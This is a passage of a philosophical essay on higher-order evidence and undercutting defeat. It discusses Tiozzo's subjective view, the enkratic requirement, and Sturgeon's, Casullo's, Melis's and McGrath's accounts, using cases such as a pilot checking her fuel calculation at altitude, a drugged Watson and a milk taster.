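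A trial also differs from Aisha's situation because the reasoning in doubt is someone else's. Jurors who learn that a witness was drunk have reason to doubt a source, as Aisha would if she found that her fuel gauge was faulty, but no new reason to doubt their own thinking. The information is higher-order evidence about the witness's beliefs, and the court can discount his testimony even though he may remain as sure as ever of what he heard. An objectivist would expect this. But a lawyer has explained to the jurors why they should doubt him, so the trials do not include the case on which the objective view and its rivals disagree, in which someone has the evidence but never sees what it means for her belief.

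## Must the agent come to judge that its belief is unjustified?

Tiozzo defends the subjective view, on which a person's own judgement that her belief is not rational, made in response to higher-order evidence, defeats the belief. He holds that someone who has the evidence but never sees what it means for her belief has not suffered higher-order defeat.

On this view, the agent's judgement that its belief is unjustified is both necessary and sufficient for defeat. Even very strong evidence does not defeat the belief unless the agent makes this judgement, and the judgement defeats the belief even if the evidence behind it is poor.

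### From the enkratic requirement to defeat

Tiozzo derives the view from the enkratic requirement. In his formulation, rationality requires that if you believe that one of your beliefs is not rational, you give it up. Aisha believes that she has enough fuel, but the warning leads her to believe that this belief is not rational. She now holds an akratic pair of beliefs, which the requirement forbids, so Tiozzo concludes that her belief about the fuel is no longer rational. The argument does not depend on the strength of her evidence.

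He defends the requirement only briefly. He points out that it is odd to believe both that the butler did it and that the evidence does not support this. He thinks that believing something against one's own judgement is at least as strange as failing to intend what one thinks one ought to do. He also acknowledges that philosophers who reject the requirement will have little reason to accept his view.

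The requirement concerns which beliefs a person may hold together, not what her evidence supports. If Aisha has excellent evidence that her belief is irrational but forms no opinion about whether it is, she has not violated the requirement. Tiozzo therefore thinks that an objectivist cannot use the requirement as he does. An objectivist needs a further premise that connects rational belief with evidence, such as the evidentialism in Skipper's proof.

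Knoks (2021) treats the apparent clash between following one's total evidence and obeying such a rule as a puzzle about rationality, because both requirements are widely accepted.

### Which belief has to go?

The enkratic requirement has two readings, which differ in how much of the sentence the word "requires" governs. Let J stand for "Aisha judges that her belief about the fuel is not rational", B for "Aisha has that belief", and O for "rationality requires that":

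Narrow scope: if J, then O(not B)

Wide scope: O(if J, then not B)

On the narrow-scope reading, once Aisha makes the judgement, rationality requires her to give up her belief about the fuel. On the wide-scope reading, rationality requires only that she not have both the belief and the judgement. She can comply either by giving up the belief or by deciding that the judgement was a mistake. Similarly, the woman who intends to catch the morning ferry can become coherent either by setting an alarm or by abandoning the trip.

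Tiozzo prefers the wide-scope reading, partly because the higher-order evidence in these cases is misleading. He thinks the narrow-scope reading has absurd results. On that reading, someone who thinks it is rational to believe that the moon is made of green cheese is rationally required to believe it. This example is about judging a belief rational, while the subjective view is about judging a belief irrational, but the same problem arises there. Someone who talks himself into thinking it is irrational to believe that the moon exists would be rationally required to stop believing it.

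The wide-scope reading avoids these results, but it does not by itself establish Tiozzo's conclusion. It implies that Aisha must change something, whereas he needs her belief about the fuel to have lost its justification. Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, press this objection against Jennifer Lackey, who introduced the term "doxastic defeater" for a belief or doubt that defeats another belief simply because the person has it, whether or not it is justified. As they reconstruct her argument, a belief and its doxastic defeater are incoherent together, and it is irrational to be incoherent. A belief that helps make someone irrational is not justified, so the original belief has lost its justification.

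Graham and Lyons deny that a person's irrationality shows that a particular belief of hers is at fault. Suppose a belief rests on very strong evidence, and her doubt about it comes from wishful thinking or a brain tumour. They think she should drop the doubt and keep the belief, because dropping a well-supported belief would not correct the mistake of having an unfounded doubt. They add that even philosophers who base all justification on coherence would tell her to keep whichever of the two fits better with her other beliefs.

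They also explain why the opposite verdict is tempting. "Given that she believes her senses are unreliable, she should stop believing what she sees" sounds like common sense, but it is ambiguous between the two readings. Suppose someone irrationally believes that a tank of piranhas is a hologram. Given that belief, he ought to be willing to put his hand in the water, but it doesn't follow that doing so is rational.

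In his later paper, Tiozzo replies that Graham and Lyons are mistaken about how long defeat has to last. He agrees that the person can become coherent again by giving up the doubt. But he argues that the doubt defeats her original belief as soon as she has it, so even if she later drops the doubt, it was a real, though temporary, defeater.

This shows that defeat could be brief, but not that it damages the right belief. If belonging to an incoherent pair is enough to damage a belief, then Aisha's belief about the fuel should damage her doubt as much as the doubt damages the belief. A defender of the subjective view could answer that Aisha's doubt is about her belief, while her belief is only about fuel and so gives her no reason to think the doubt irrational. That seems right to me as a description of higher-order doubt, but the wide-scope requirement does not include this asymmetry, and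 Tiozzo does not argue for it.

### A whim and a warning

Tiozzo illustrates the sufficiency claim with a Watson who examines a crime scene without Holmes. Watson carefully evaluates the clues and correctly concludes that the butler did it. Then, on a whim, he suspects that someone has slipped a mind-distorting drug into his coffee. He decides that he cannot trust his evaluation, and so comes to believe that his belief about the butler is not rational. Tiozzo accepts that this defeats the belief about the butler, and says that the quality of the higher-order evidence is not crucial.

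The case fits awkwardly with Tiozzo's own definition, which requires the judgement to be a response to higher-order evidence. He describes the whim as poor evidence that Watson has been drugged. If a whim counts as evidence at all, this requirement excludes almost nothing, and if it doesn't, the definition does not cover the case.

In another version of the case, Watson reaches the same correct conclusion and then finds an empty vial beside the coffee pot. The label names a drug that ruins people's reasoning without their noticing, and Holmes has tested the dregs and found the drug in them. By luck, Watson's cup came from a different pot, but he has no way of knowing. He understands what Holmes tells him, but he is proud of having solved the case, so he decides the drug must not work on him and goes on believing that the butler did it.

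On the subjective view, the Watson who doubts himself without good reason loses his justification, while the Watson who has an excellent reason for doubt but feels none keeps his. The objective view implies the opposite in both cases. Tiozzo's verdict on the first Watson has some plausibility, since he could hardly tell the police that the butler did it while adding that his belief was unjustified. But the obvious advice to him is to notice that his self-doubt is baseless. The verdict on the second Watson is harder to accept, because only vanity keeps him from judging his belief unjustified.

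### Can a groundless doubt defeat a good belief?

Other philosophers had already argued that one belief can defeat another without itself being justified. Alvin Plantinga does so in *The Nature of Defeaters*, part of his book *Warranted Christian Belief*. In one of his examples, he has believed for years, on a reliable uncle's word, that you come from Yankton, South Dakota. You then sincerely tell him that you come from New Haven. Your parents lied to you about this, so neither of you has a well-founded belief about New Haven, but he should still give up his belief about Yankton. Few people would object, since he had every reason to trust you.

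In Plantinga's other, more controversial example, a man has always thought you well disposed towards him, but he becomes paranoid, and it now seems obvious to him that you are trying to destroy his academic reputation. Plantinga thinks that this irrational belief defeats the man's earlier, rational one. He distinguishes internal rationality, which is responding properly to how things seem, from external rationality, which also requires that whatever makes them seem that way is working properly. The paranoid man is externally irrational. But since your hostility now seems far more obvious to him than your goodwill, internal rationality requires him to stop believing in your goodwill.

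Michael Bergmann holds more generally that a belief is justified only if the person does not take it to be epistemically inappropriate. On his view, a person who does take it that way is not justified in holding it, even if they have no good reason to take it that way. If you became convinced that you were a brain in a vat, he says, you would no longer be justified in believing that you have hands.

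William Alston objected that a belief can defeat another only if it has better credentials. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergmann answers that this may be good advice about which belief to give up, but that it does not settle whether the belief with better credentials is justified in the meantime. If you believe that you are in a vat, you might do best to give up that belief, but Bergmann thinks that until you do, your belief that you have hands is unjustified. This resembles Tiozzo's reply about temporary defeaters, and like that reply, it does not explain why the well-supported belief should be the one that loses its justification.

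Alexander's *Unjustified Defeaters* (2017) criticises Bergmann's account and a similar one by James Pryor. Alexander accepts that an unjustified belief can be a defeater if it is rational, all things considered. But his criticisms apply to anyone who thinks that merely having a doubt is enough for defeat, and Tiozzo tries to answer them.

One objection is that a belief without evidential support is not part of a person's evidence, so it is hard to see why it should affect what she may rationally believe. Tiozzo replies that defeat of this kind is a matter of structural rationality. Whether a person's beliefs cohere depends on which beliefs she has, not on how she came by them.

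Alexander also argues that a groundless doubt will usually fail to defeat a belief, because whatever makes the doubt groundless already counts against it. For example, someone who thinks he is a brain in a vat has many other beliefs that imply he is not. Tiozzo adds that the thought does not cohere with the person's other beliefs, such as that he wears gloves to keep his hands warm. But a groundless gut feeling that an informant is untrustworthy may conflict with nothing else the person thinks, and Tiozzo holds that such a doubt can defeat a belief based on the informant's word. If a doubt has to cohere with the person's other beliefs, then having it is not always enough for defeat. In that case, the belief that one is a brain in a vat, which Tiozzo uses as an example of a doxastic defeater, may not be one.

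A further objection is that if unjustified beliefs can take justification away, they should also be able to provide it. Most defenders of unjustified defeaters deny this, but Alexander finds the denial arbitrary, and it is especially hard to maintain when a belief restores justification by defeating a defeater. Tiozzo accepts that unjustified beliefs can provide justification. His example is Descartes's madman, who believes his head is made of glass. Tiozzo says that if this belief fits with the rest of what the man thinks, he is justified in believing he needs to wear a football helmet at all times. The justification is only structural, since the man has no good evidence that his head is fragile. Alston thought such results made rationality far too subjective. Tiozzo replies that this amounts to rejecting structural rationality altogether, and that anyone who does so has to explain why incoherent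 people seem clearly irrational to us.

### Can people avoid defeat by not asking?

If the judgement is also necessary, people who never make it are immune to defeat. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, raises problems of this kind for Sturgeon's view that evidence undercuts a belief only in combination with the person's beliefs about what that belief is based on. Klenk (2018), in *Survival of Defeat*, presents them as objections to subjective accounts in general. On such accounts, a child who does not understand how lighting affects the look of colours could learn that a red light is shining on a wall and still be justified in believing the wall is red. A man who thinks his eyesight is reliable because he drinks Mountain Dew every morning could learn that he is short-sighted and still be justified in trusting his eyes, since short-sightedness has nothing to do with Mountain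 Dew.

The child is a poor test between the subjective and objective views. On Tiozzo's account of having evidence, a child who cannot understand the significance of the light does not have the light as evidence, so an objectivist who accepts that account should also say that the child's belief remains justified. A better test would be a child who responds sensibly to warnings but has no concept of a justified belief. Philosophers disagree about whether such a child is possible. In *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, Hofmann argues against the claim that a person must have the concept of a belief to respond to reasons, and rejects an argument for that claim based on undercutting defeaters. If he is right, a child could lose justification for a belief without being able to think about her beliefs.

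Dogmatic adults are the more serious problem, because they have all the abilities they need to doubt their beliefs. Tiozzo himself describes someone who consults the tea leaves, concludes that his head is made of glass, and then decides that every source of evidence to the contrary is untrustworthy. After that, no evidence can make him doubt his belief. Casullo objects that justification would be too easy to get if people could protect their beliefs this way. Klenk observes that this makes it sound as though people choose what to believe, which they probably cannot do. But Casullo's objection does not depend on choice, because a man's pride can stop him from doubting himself, and so protect his beliefs, without his choosing anything.

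A further question is whether the judgement has to be conscious. Alston imagined a man with substantial evidence that a mad scientist has been interfering with his senses for years. The man accepts that he can't trust his senses, but as he is about to cross a street he sees a truck coming, forgets his doubts for a moment and believes what he sees. His senses are in fact working well, and Alston says that he knows a truck is coming. Bergmann tells a similar story about Chuck, who has a disorder that makes him think that anything people tell him between 4:15 and 4:30 in the afternoon is unreliable. Chuck wakes from a nap at 4:20 and finds workmen digging up his front yard, and one of them tells him truthfully that they are repairing the water line. Chuck would dismiss the report if he thought about the time, but he doesn't, and Bergmann thinks that most people would say he knows what the men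 are doing.

Both stories concern knowledge, which may not follow the same rules as justification, and both make the doubt look silly or remote. The verdict is harder to accept if the doubt is well founded. Suppose that Aisha has decided, after careful study, never to trust a sum she does at high altitude. She then does one on a flight and, in the rush, forgets her decision. If only conscious judgements defeat beliefs, her belief is justified because she forgot. If a standing conviction is enough, her belief is defeated even though she has not considered whether to trust this particular sum. The subjective view then depends less on how things look to her at the time.

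Plantinga gives some support to the idea that a person must notice something to have a defeater. The logician Gottlob Frege once believed that for every condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Bertrand Russell wrote to him that this leads to a contradiction, because there can be no set of all the sets that are not members of themselves. On Plantinga's account, Frege had no defeater until he understood the problem. But Frege had to notice only the contradiction and did not also have to judge that he had been unjustified, so the example supports a weaker condition than Tiozzo's.

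### Disputed subjects

Tiozzo presents this dependence on the person's response as an advantage. Well-informed people disagree about philosophy, morality and politics. If evidence of disagreement is strong evidence that one's belief is not rational, then on the objective view many beliefs in these areas lose their justification. Tiozzo thinks this conflicts with our intuitions, since we generally do not accept that nobody knows anything about morality.

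The subjective view has this result much less often, because on that view people's beliefs are affected only if they draw the sceptical conclusion. Tiozzo thinks they often won't, because they are reluctant to give up opinions they cherish.

The argument is uncomfortable because it saves beliefs by relying on people's failure to respond well to their evidence. Two people might hold the same view about capital punishment for the same reasons and know equally well how many thoughtful people disagree. One takes the disagreement seriously and concludes that her belief is not rational, while the other is too attached to her opinion to consider this. On the subjective view, only the more conscientious person loses her justification. Tiozzo says that, ideally, a person with such evidence would come to believe that her belief is not rational, so the argument would not protect ideal thinkers from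 scepticism.

The intuition he appeals to also seems to be about more than coherence, since people who say they know slavery is wrong don't mean merely that this belief fits with their other opinions. An objectivist could instead respect the intuition by denying that disagreement on such questions is strong evidence of error, for example because the people who disagree are not equally well placed to judge.

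### What an idealised agent would think

Some philosophers try to keep the subjective view's sufficiency claim while closing the loophole for dogmatists. Bergmann holds that a belief is also defeated when the person ought to take it to be defeated, even if she does not. In one example, Jill has bet her brother that their parents are not at home. She then sees them coming home but still believes that she will soon collect $300. She has not connected what she saw with the bet, but she should have, and Bergmann says this is enough to defeat her belief.

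What she should have concluded depends on what a person whose mind was working properly would conclude in her place. Plantinga saw that a properly working mind might not always follow the evidence. Someone with a serious disease might recover more often if he stayed optimistic, so a healthy mind might keep him hopeful whatever the statistics showed. The statistics would still count against his belief that he will recover. Plantinga therefore defines a purely epistemic defeater by what a person would give up if the processes sustaining the belief aimed only at truth.

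Klenk calls this combination subjectivist idealism and rejects both it and the simpler view. In *Objectivist conditions for defeat and evolutionary debunking arguments*, published a year after his book, he uses the name moderate subjectivists for defenders of the simpler view, who hold that taking a belief to be defeated is enough to defeat it. Klenk agrees with Casullo that their view makes justification too easy to obtain. He adds that philosophers who debate whether an evolutionary explanation of morality undermines moral beliefs want to know whether it gives people good reason to abandon those beliefs, not whether it will persuade them to.

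He grants that a subjective notion of defeat is sometimes useful. A court might need it to understand why a psychotic defendant ignored his victims' protests that he was not the devil. But courts also ask whether a defendant should have considered some piece of information, and a purely subjective notion doesn't help them answer that.

Klenk admits that subjectivist idealism avoids most of Casullo's objections, since the dogmatist ought to have a doubt even if he lacks one. But Klenk objects that the view's two halves rest on incompatible ideas. A person's own doubt is supposed to matter because her perspective has authority over the status of her beliefs, which implies that a belief she has no doubt about should not be undermined. The idealised agent's doubt is supposed to matter because proper functioning has authority, which implies that a doubt caused by malfunction should not count.

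Klenk illustrates the conflict with Steve, who starts an office job and believes he will pass the three-month probationary period. Four weeks later, his partner of two months leaves him. He becomes deeply depressed and decides that nobody can bear his company for longer than two months. His colleagues are as friendly as ever and his boss seems satisfied, but Steve stops believing that he will keep the job and starts applying for others. From his own perspective, the doubt has defeated his belief. A properly functioning Steve would notice that nothing has changed at work, which would defeat the doubt and leave the original belief as justified as before. Klenk concludes that subjectivist idealists cannot say whether Steve's belief is defeated.

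Bergmann replied to Klenk that a single explanation covers both halves. Any way of forming beliefs that produces justified ones would include giving up beliefs one takes to be defeated, so Steve would violate proper function if he kept his belief, just as Jill does. Klenk asks why every such way of forming beliefs must include this. He thinks the only answer is that the person's own perspective has authority, so there are still two explanations.

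The charge of inconsistency is weaker than the complaint about motivation. On Bergmann's account, what an idealised agent would think can add a defeater, but it doesn't directly cancel one the person already has. The verdicts on Steve conflict only if a doubt stops defeating a belief once the doubt is itself defeated. Graham and Lyons raise a similar issue about Lackey, who often describes her doxastic defeaters as "undefeated". They ask why it should matter whether a doubt has been defeated if it need not be justified to defeat a belief. Bergmann could say that it doesn't matter, and that Steve's doubt defeats his belief for as long as he has it. This would make his view consistent, but it would also mean no amount of reassuring evidence could restore Steve's justification until he gave up the doubt.

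Klenk concludes that philosophers should be objectivists about undercutting defeat, or at least admit that subjectivist idealists are talking about two different concepts. He concedes that objectivists need to develop their view further, since their existing accounts do not support evolutionary arguments against moral beliefs.

### One question or two?

Tiozzo accepts something like this division. In his earlier paper he considers the objection that something must be wrong with Watson if he ignores Holmes's testimony. He agrees, but says the fault is substantive. Watson has failed to respond correctly to his evidence, so his belief that the clues support the butler's guilt is not rational. His belief that the butler did it can still be structurally rational, because it coheres with everything else he thinks.

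The later paper turns this reply into a general theory, on which evidential defeaters, which need support from the person's evidence, remove substantive rationality, and doxastic defeaters remove structural rationality. Tiozzo takes the main argument for distinguishing the two kinds of rationality from Daniel Fogal and Alex Worsnip. Suppose Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but does not believe that he himself can fly. Tom seems to have made two different kinds of mistake. He has ignored his evidence about who he is, and he has failed to draw an obvious conclusion from his beliefs. Some philosophers reject the division and try to explain one kind of rationality in terms of the other, and Ralph Wedgwood argues that the two coincide.

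If the division is sound, it resolves part of the dispute. Both sides can agree that the Watson with the whim is incoherent even though his evidence is good, and that the Watson who dismissed the vial is coherent even though he mishandled his evidence. They can still disagree about whether incoherence alone removes justification. Graham and Lyons think it does not. In their view, a defeater works by changing a person's total evidence, and even a justified doubt does not defeat a belief merely by clashing with it.

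A larger disagreement also remains about which of the dogmatist's beliefs is at fault. In the earlier paper, Tiozzo faults Watson's belief about what the clues support, but argues that Watson's evidence can still support the butler's guilt whatever Holmes says. If so, Watson's belief about the butler passes both tests, since his evidence supports it and it fits with his other beliefs. The same would be true of Aisha's belief about the fuel if she dismissed the warning. Tiozzo could criticise her opinion of her own reasoning, but not the belief about the fuel that she acts on when she flies to Hawaii.

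Tiozzo is less lenient in the later paper. He says that a person is substantively irrational if she has reason to believe that something is wrong with the source of her justification, provided that the evidence is within her reach. This condition allows him to criticise Aisha's belief about the fuel itself, but it is close to the objective view he set out to replace. It also weakens his argument against scepticism. If widespread disagreement gives people reason to distrust the way they form their moral beliefs, they are substantively irrational to keep those beliefs, however coherent the beliefs are.

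The division also does not tell a person what to believe when the two kinds of rationality conflict. Suppose Watson's evidence supports both the butler's guilt and the claim that the clues fail to show it. If he believes both, he is incoherent, and if he gives up either belief, he departs from his evidence. Someone who accepts the division can say that he will fall short in one way or the other. But Watson still has to decide whether to accuse the butler, and to do that he needs to know which failing matters more.

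## Must the agent know what its belief is based on?

Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, defends a weaker requirement than Tiozzo's. On his view, a warning can defeat a person's belief even if she never judges the belief irrational, but only if she thinks the belief rests on the source the warning is about. So if Aisha misremembers her own calculation as something the ground crew told her, the warning about her altitude leaves her belief justified.

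### Pollock's definition

Sturgeon reaches this view by criticising Pollock, who gives an account of undercutting that doesn't depend on where the person thinks her belief came from. *Undercutting Defeat* (McGrath 2021) gives the exact definition that Pollock and Joseph Cruz published in 1999.

Pollock and Cruz treat reasons as mental states, such as beliefs and experiences. A state M is a reason to believe Q if a person could become justified in believing Q by basing that belief on M. Another state, M*, defeats this reason if M and M* together are not a reason to believe Q. M* is an undercutting defeater if it defeats the reason and also gives the person reason to doubt or deny this conditional:

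She would not be in state M unless Q were true.

In the case of the red wall, M is the experience of seeing a red wall and Q is the claim that the wall is red. Once the observer learns about the red light, she has reason to deny that she would have this experience only if the wall were red. If M is a belief in some premise P, the conditional is about the premise and not about the state of believing it:

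P would not be true unless Q were true.

Pollock and Cruz also define an undercutter more simply, as a reason to think that P does not guarantee Q in the circumstances. In *Empirical Justification and Defeasibility*, Comesaña points out that they could have defined it more directly, as a reason to think that M is no reason to believe Q. He supposes that Pollock avoided this definition because it would apply only to people who have the concept of a reason.

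McGrath simplifies the definition by dropping the clause that M* defeats the reason. He takes Pollock to think that undercutters defeat a belief because they are reasons to doubt the conditional, so the clause should be unnecessary. The simplified definition implies that any reason to doubt the conditional removes the justification, whatever the person believes about her sources, and a counterexample could refute that.

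Sturgeon finds it puzzling that a reason to doubt the conditional should undermine a belief. A reason to think that the wall is white counts against believing that it is red, since the wall can't be both. But someone can consistently believe that the wall is red and deny that it looks red to her because it is red. She should do both if she knows about the red light and a friend who painted the wall has told her it is red. So Sturgeon thinks a belief about the source of her belief is also needed to explain why learning about the light undermines what she believes on the basis of looking.

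### The milk taster

Sturgeon's main counterexample is a woman who tastes some milk to see whether it has gone off. She thinks she is judging by taste alone, but like most people, she bases her belief that the milk is fine on both taste and smell, and more on smell. Someone she trusts then tells her that her nose is blocked and that she is having random hallucinations of smell. On reflection, she denies that her whole experience of the milk, smell included, came about because the milk was fine. She still believes that it is fine, and Sturgeon thinks she is right to.

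McGrath agrees with the verdict but thinks the example needs repair. The woman has no reason to doubt her sense of taste, so she can reason that she would not have had that taste in her mouth unless the milk were fine. Since the smell makes no difference to this, hallucinated or not, she can also reason that she would not have had the taste and the smell together unless the milk were fine. She therefore has no reason to doubt Pollock's conditional. In McGrath's version, her belief rests on smell alone. The news about her nose is now a reason to doubt the conditional, but she still seems justified.

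Sturgeon's second example already takes this form. A worker sorts objects on a conveyor belt into two varieties. She thinks she tells them apart by sight, but they look the same to her and she is really responding to subtle differences in smell. When someone tells her that her sense of smell is unreliable, she sees no reason to change her mind about the object in front of her.

McGrath sees no reason to think that people lose their justification for a belief when they unknowingly base it on a source they believe to be unreliable. An ideal thinker would never do this, he says, but only because she would know what her beliefs are based on, which ordinary people often don't.

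### Doubting the wrong source

Sturgeon replaces Pollock's account with a condition that mentions the person's view of her own belief. Suppose that she believes P, and let U and B stand for two further claims:

U: source S is untrustworthy about whether P is true.

B: her belief that P is based on source S.

Believing U undercuts her belief that P if and only if she believes B.

The agent need not be certain what her belief is based on. The belief is undermined if she thinks it is likely to rest on a source she considers untrustworthy. The milk taster believes that smell is untrustworthy but not that her belief rests on smell, so her belief is not undermined.

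People can usually meet the condition because they keep track of how they learn things. Sturgeon argues for this with an unpublished thought experiment by the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. A burglar plans to look at a house and break in only if she sees no alarm. Before she looks, how likely she thinks she is to break in depends on whether there is an alarm:

Cr(break in | alarm) < Cr(break in | no alarm)

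The burglar looks and seems to see an alarm. The two values should now be equal, and both low. Even if she is mistaken and there is no alarm, she will walk away, because the alarm could affect her decision only through what she saw, and she has finished looking. Sturgeon concludes that she has both changed her mind about the house and registered that her new belief came from looking. The example is convincing about the burglar, but she planned in advance to look and to act on what she saw. It is less clear that a dog or a baby registers where its beliefs come from.

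Sturgeon's condition depends on what a person thinks her belief is based on, not on what it is actually based on, and this has an odd consequence. Suppose a teacher reads her class's essays carefully and concludes on their merits that her nephew's is the best. Later she comes to believe that she ranked it first only because she is fond of him, and she knows that fondness is a poor guide to an essay's quality. On Sturgeon's condition, her doubts about fondness undercut her belief, even though fondness did not influence her ranking.

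McGrath, who credits the point to Comesaña, objects that this is no longer undercutting. An undercutter is supposed to attack the connection between a belief and its actual ground, and the teacher has learned nothing that weakens the connection between the essay's merits and her conclusion. He thinks Sturgeon has instead described a third kind of defeat, in which a person has reason to think her belief is unreliably based. McGrath calls this higher-order defeat.

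The objection is more to the classification than to the verdict. It would be strange for the teacher to award her nephew the prize while thinking that only fondness had led her to choose him. Higher-order defeat in McGrath's sense is also close to what philosophers have in mind when they discuss the pilot, so Sturgeon's condition may be a better account of Aisha's case than of the wall case.

The opposite mistake about one's motives is probably more common. Suppose fondness did decide the ranking, but the teacher sincerely believes she was judging the prose. A colleague reminds her that teachers overrate pupils they are fond of. She agrees but doesn't apply this to herself. On Sturgeon's condition, the reminder does not defeat her belief, but that does not make the belief justified. If it rests on fondness, she never held it on good grounds, so it had no doxastic justification to lose.

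### Belief about the source, or reason for it?

Casullo thinks that Sturgeon's condition is both too strong and too weak. Moretti and Piazza report his suggested amendment in *Defeaters in current epistemology*. The person must be justified in believing that the source is untrustworthy. She must also have some reason to believe that her belief rests on that source, but she doesn't have to believe that it does.

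This changes whether people who misjudge their own motives have justified beliefs. If the teacher who read carefully suspects on a whim that she is playing favourites, she has no reason to believe that her ranking rests on fondness, so it stays justified. If her sister points out that she has ranked her nephew first in every competition he has ever entered, she does have a reason, and the justification for her belief is threatened even if she refuses to see the connection. The milk taster's belief also becomes less secure. If she once read that much of what people call taste is really smell, she has some reason to think that her belief rests on smell, whether or not she remembers this as she drinks.

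Taken literally, "some reason" is a low standard. A slight hint of favouritism would meet it even if the teacher had much better evidence that she judged the essays fairly. A more plausible version would depend on what her evidence as a whole suggests about the source. That would bring Casullo's condition close to the objective view, except that her evidence would have to include something about what her belief is based on.

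Casullo also rejects Sturgeon's claim that rebutting and undercutting defeat work in fundamentally different ways. McGrath explains the argument through a case in which one source supports P and another supports not-P equally strongly. Sturgeon has to say that the second source cancels the first even if the person has no belief that the two are equally strong, because he holds that rebutting defeaters don't depend on beliefs about one's beliefs. Casullo asks why undercutting defeaters should be any different.

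McGrath agrees with Sturgeon that rebutting evidence can cancel a belief's support without the help of beliefs about the evidence's strength. Otherwise, animals and young children could hardly have rebutting defeaters, and it would be hard to explain why a single source can support a belief when the person has no view about how strong that support is. But this doesn't settle whether undercutting works the same way. The two still differ under Casullo's amendment, because undercutting then requires a reason to believe something about one's own belief, which rebutting doesn't seem to require.

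### Commitments a person need not have thought about

Melis (2016), in *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification*, looks for a middle position. He agrees with Sturgeon that undercutting, which he calls undermining, always involves something about how the person formed her belief. But he requires only a "higher-order commitment", which can be a belief, a presupposition or merely something she would accept if she thought about it.

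His example is someone who looks at his watch and comes to believe that it is ten o'clock. This person is committed to the claims that he got this belief from his watch and that his watch is reliable. He probably hasn't thought about either claim, but he would mention them if somebody pressed him for his reasons.

Melis argues that undercutting depends on a commitment about what your belief is based on. Suppose Adam tells you that Paul McCartney was the drummer of the Beatles, and you conclude that McCartney played in the Beatles. Lauren then tells you that Adam knows little about pop music. This undermines your belief if you think it rests on what Adam said, but not if you think it rests on what somebody else said. By contrast, if you remember leaving a book on the desk and then see that it isn't there, you should change your mind regardless of what you think your original belief was based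 on.

The commitment can also concern a particular piece of reasoning. If a logician tells a student that her proof contains a mistake, the student's belief in the theorem is undermined only if she takes it to rest on that proof. She may still be good at proofs in general. Aisha's position is similar, since the warning casts doubt on one calculation she made at altitude and not on her arithmetic as a whole.

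A person can also lose justification for a belief they haven't formed yet. Suppose Adam tells you many things and, before you have taken them in, Lauren tells you that he is a compulsive liar. You have lost your justification for believing what he said, although you don't yet have any beliefs based on it. Melis therefore extends his account to propositional justification. In that case, the commitment is that Adam's word is what supports the claims, not that any of your beliefs is based on it.

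Melis distinguishes two sets of commitments when a person is mistaken about what her belief rests on. One set concerns the source she thinks she used, and she would accept those commitments herself. The other concerns the source she really used, and it belongs to an idealised version of her who differs only in having no misconceptions about how she formed the belief. He therefore accepts that the news about the milk taster's nose defeats the justification that smell gives her belief, in the externalist sense of justification, which does not require a person to be aware of what justifies her. If justification does require awareness, she never had any from smell to lose.

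This lets Melis explain why people disagree about the case, but the requirement loses much of its interest. Sturgeon's point was that a doubt about smell should not affect someone who has no idea she is relying on smell. If an idealised self can supply the missing commitment, the doubt affects her anyway in the externalist sense, which is the same result that Pollock's definition gives for the milk taster.

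### Inference and experience

McGrath thinks that Pollock and Sturgeon are each right about a different kind of belief. Some beliefs are inferential, or drawn as conclusions from a person's other beliefs, while others come directly from experience. He argues that an inferential belief can be undercut even if the person has no belief about its source, and that nothing can defeat a belief based directly on experience by attacking only its connection to that experience.

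He supports the first part with another version of Sturgeon's poll, in which people answer by tossing a coin. A pollster has inferred from a random sample of Texans how the state will vote. Once she learns that they answered by tossing coins, her conclusion is no longer justified, and this seems true even if she has never thought about what she based it on.

One explanation appeals to the "taking condition" on inference, the condition that a person infers a conclusion from a premise only if she takes the premise to support it. The pollster must take the respondents' answers to show how Texans will vote, and once she knows about the coins, she is no longer entitled to do so. She therefore may not make the inference or keep relying on it. Throughout, she is thinking about polls and voters, not about her own mind.

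One reason to accept the taking condition is that it explains why it sounds incoherent to say, "The streets are wet, so it has rained, but wet streets are no sign of rain." Another is that it distinguishes inferring something from merely being reminded of it. But it is hard to say what taking is. If it is a further belief, that belief presumably needs justification too, which threatens a regress. John Broome suggests that the belief is implicit and is just a disposition to reason from the premise to the conclusion, which might avoid the regress.

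McGrath doesn't want his case to depend on whether the taking condition is true, so he offers a second explanation that doesn't use it. We can criticise a person for an inference even when all her premises are true. If she has reason to doubt that her premises support her conclusion, it is inappropriate for her to draw it, whatever inferring turns out to involve.

Neither explanation carries over to experience. The milk taster has an experience of smell and forms her belief, without reasoning from the premise that she is having that experience. If she doubts that such an experience guarantees good milk, it would be wrong for her to argue, "I am having this experience, so the milk is fine," but she never argues this way. From her doubt she can conclude at most that her belief is probably unreliable if she relies on smell. For this to lead her to doubt her belief, she must also think that she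 relies on smell.

The division gives a debatable result when people are wrong about what their beliefs are based on. Suppose the pollster's belief is based on the poll, but she is convinced that it is based on some other good evidence. McGrath thinks the coins still defeat her belief, because a person is answerable for the basis she really has. On Sturgeon's condition, the coins do not defeat it. From her own perspective, the pollster is in much the same position as the milk taster, since both have learned that a source is bad and both think they used a different one. Intuition alone hardly separates the two cases, so anyone who wants to treat them differently has to rely on McGrath's explanation.

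On McGrath's account, Aisha's altitude undermines her belief only if she connects the warning with the way she formed the belief, even though the belief is inferential. This is because her altitude gives her a reason to think that her belief is unreliably based, but doesn't affect the connection between her figures and the fuel. The coin tosses are different because they break the connection between the answers and the election. If Aisha thinks that the ground crew gave her the answer, she doesn't connect the warning with how she formed her belief, so the belief is not undermined. But if Skipper is right that a warning changes what a person may take her evidence to show, Aisha's altitude is a reason for her not to infer the answer from the figures, and her false memory doesn't protect her belief.

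### Seeing, hearing and forgetting

McGrath's view of experience has a consequence that he finds implausible. Many philosophers think that people see that a wall is red, or that something is an eggplant, without inferring it. If so, learning that there are fake eggplants around could defeat the belief only if combined with a further thought about one's own mind, such as, "I am relying on my eyesight, and it is unreliable here." It would be more natural to say, "It looks like an eggplant, but it could easily be one of the fakes," which mentions only the object.

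He concludes that such beliefs are probably inferential. A person infers that the object is an eggplant from the fact that it looks like one, and learning about the fakes undermines this inference just as the coins undermine the pollster's. Similarly, if you learn that an informant is insincere, you should no longer infer that something is true from the informant's saying it, and you need no views about your own mind to see this. By contrast, evidence that you are hallucinating is evidence about you, so it is less surprising that it undermines a belief only through another belief about your sources.

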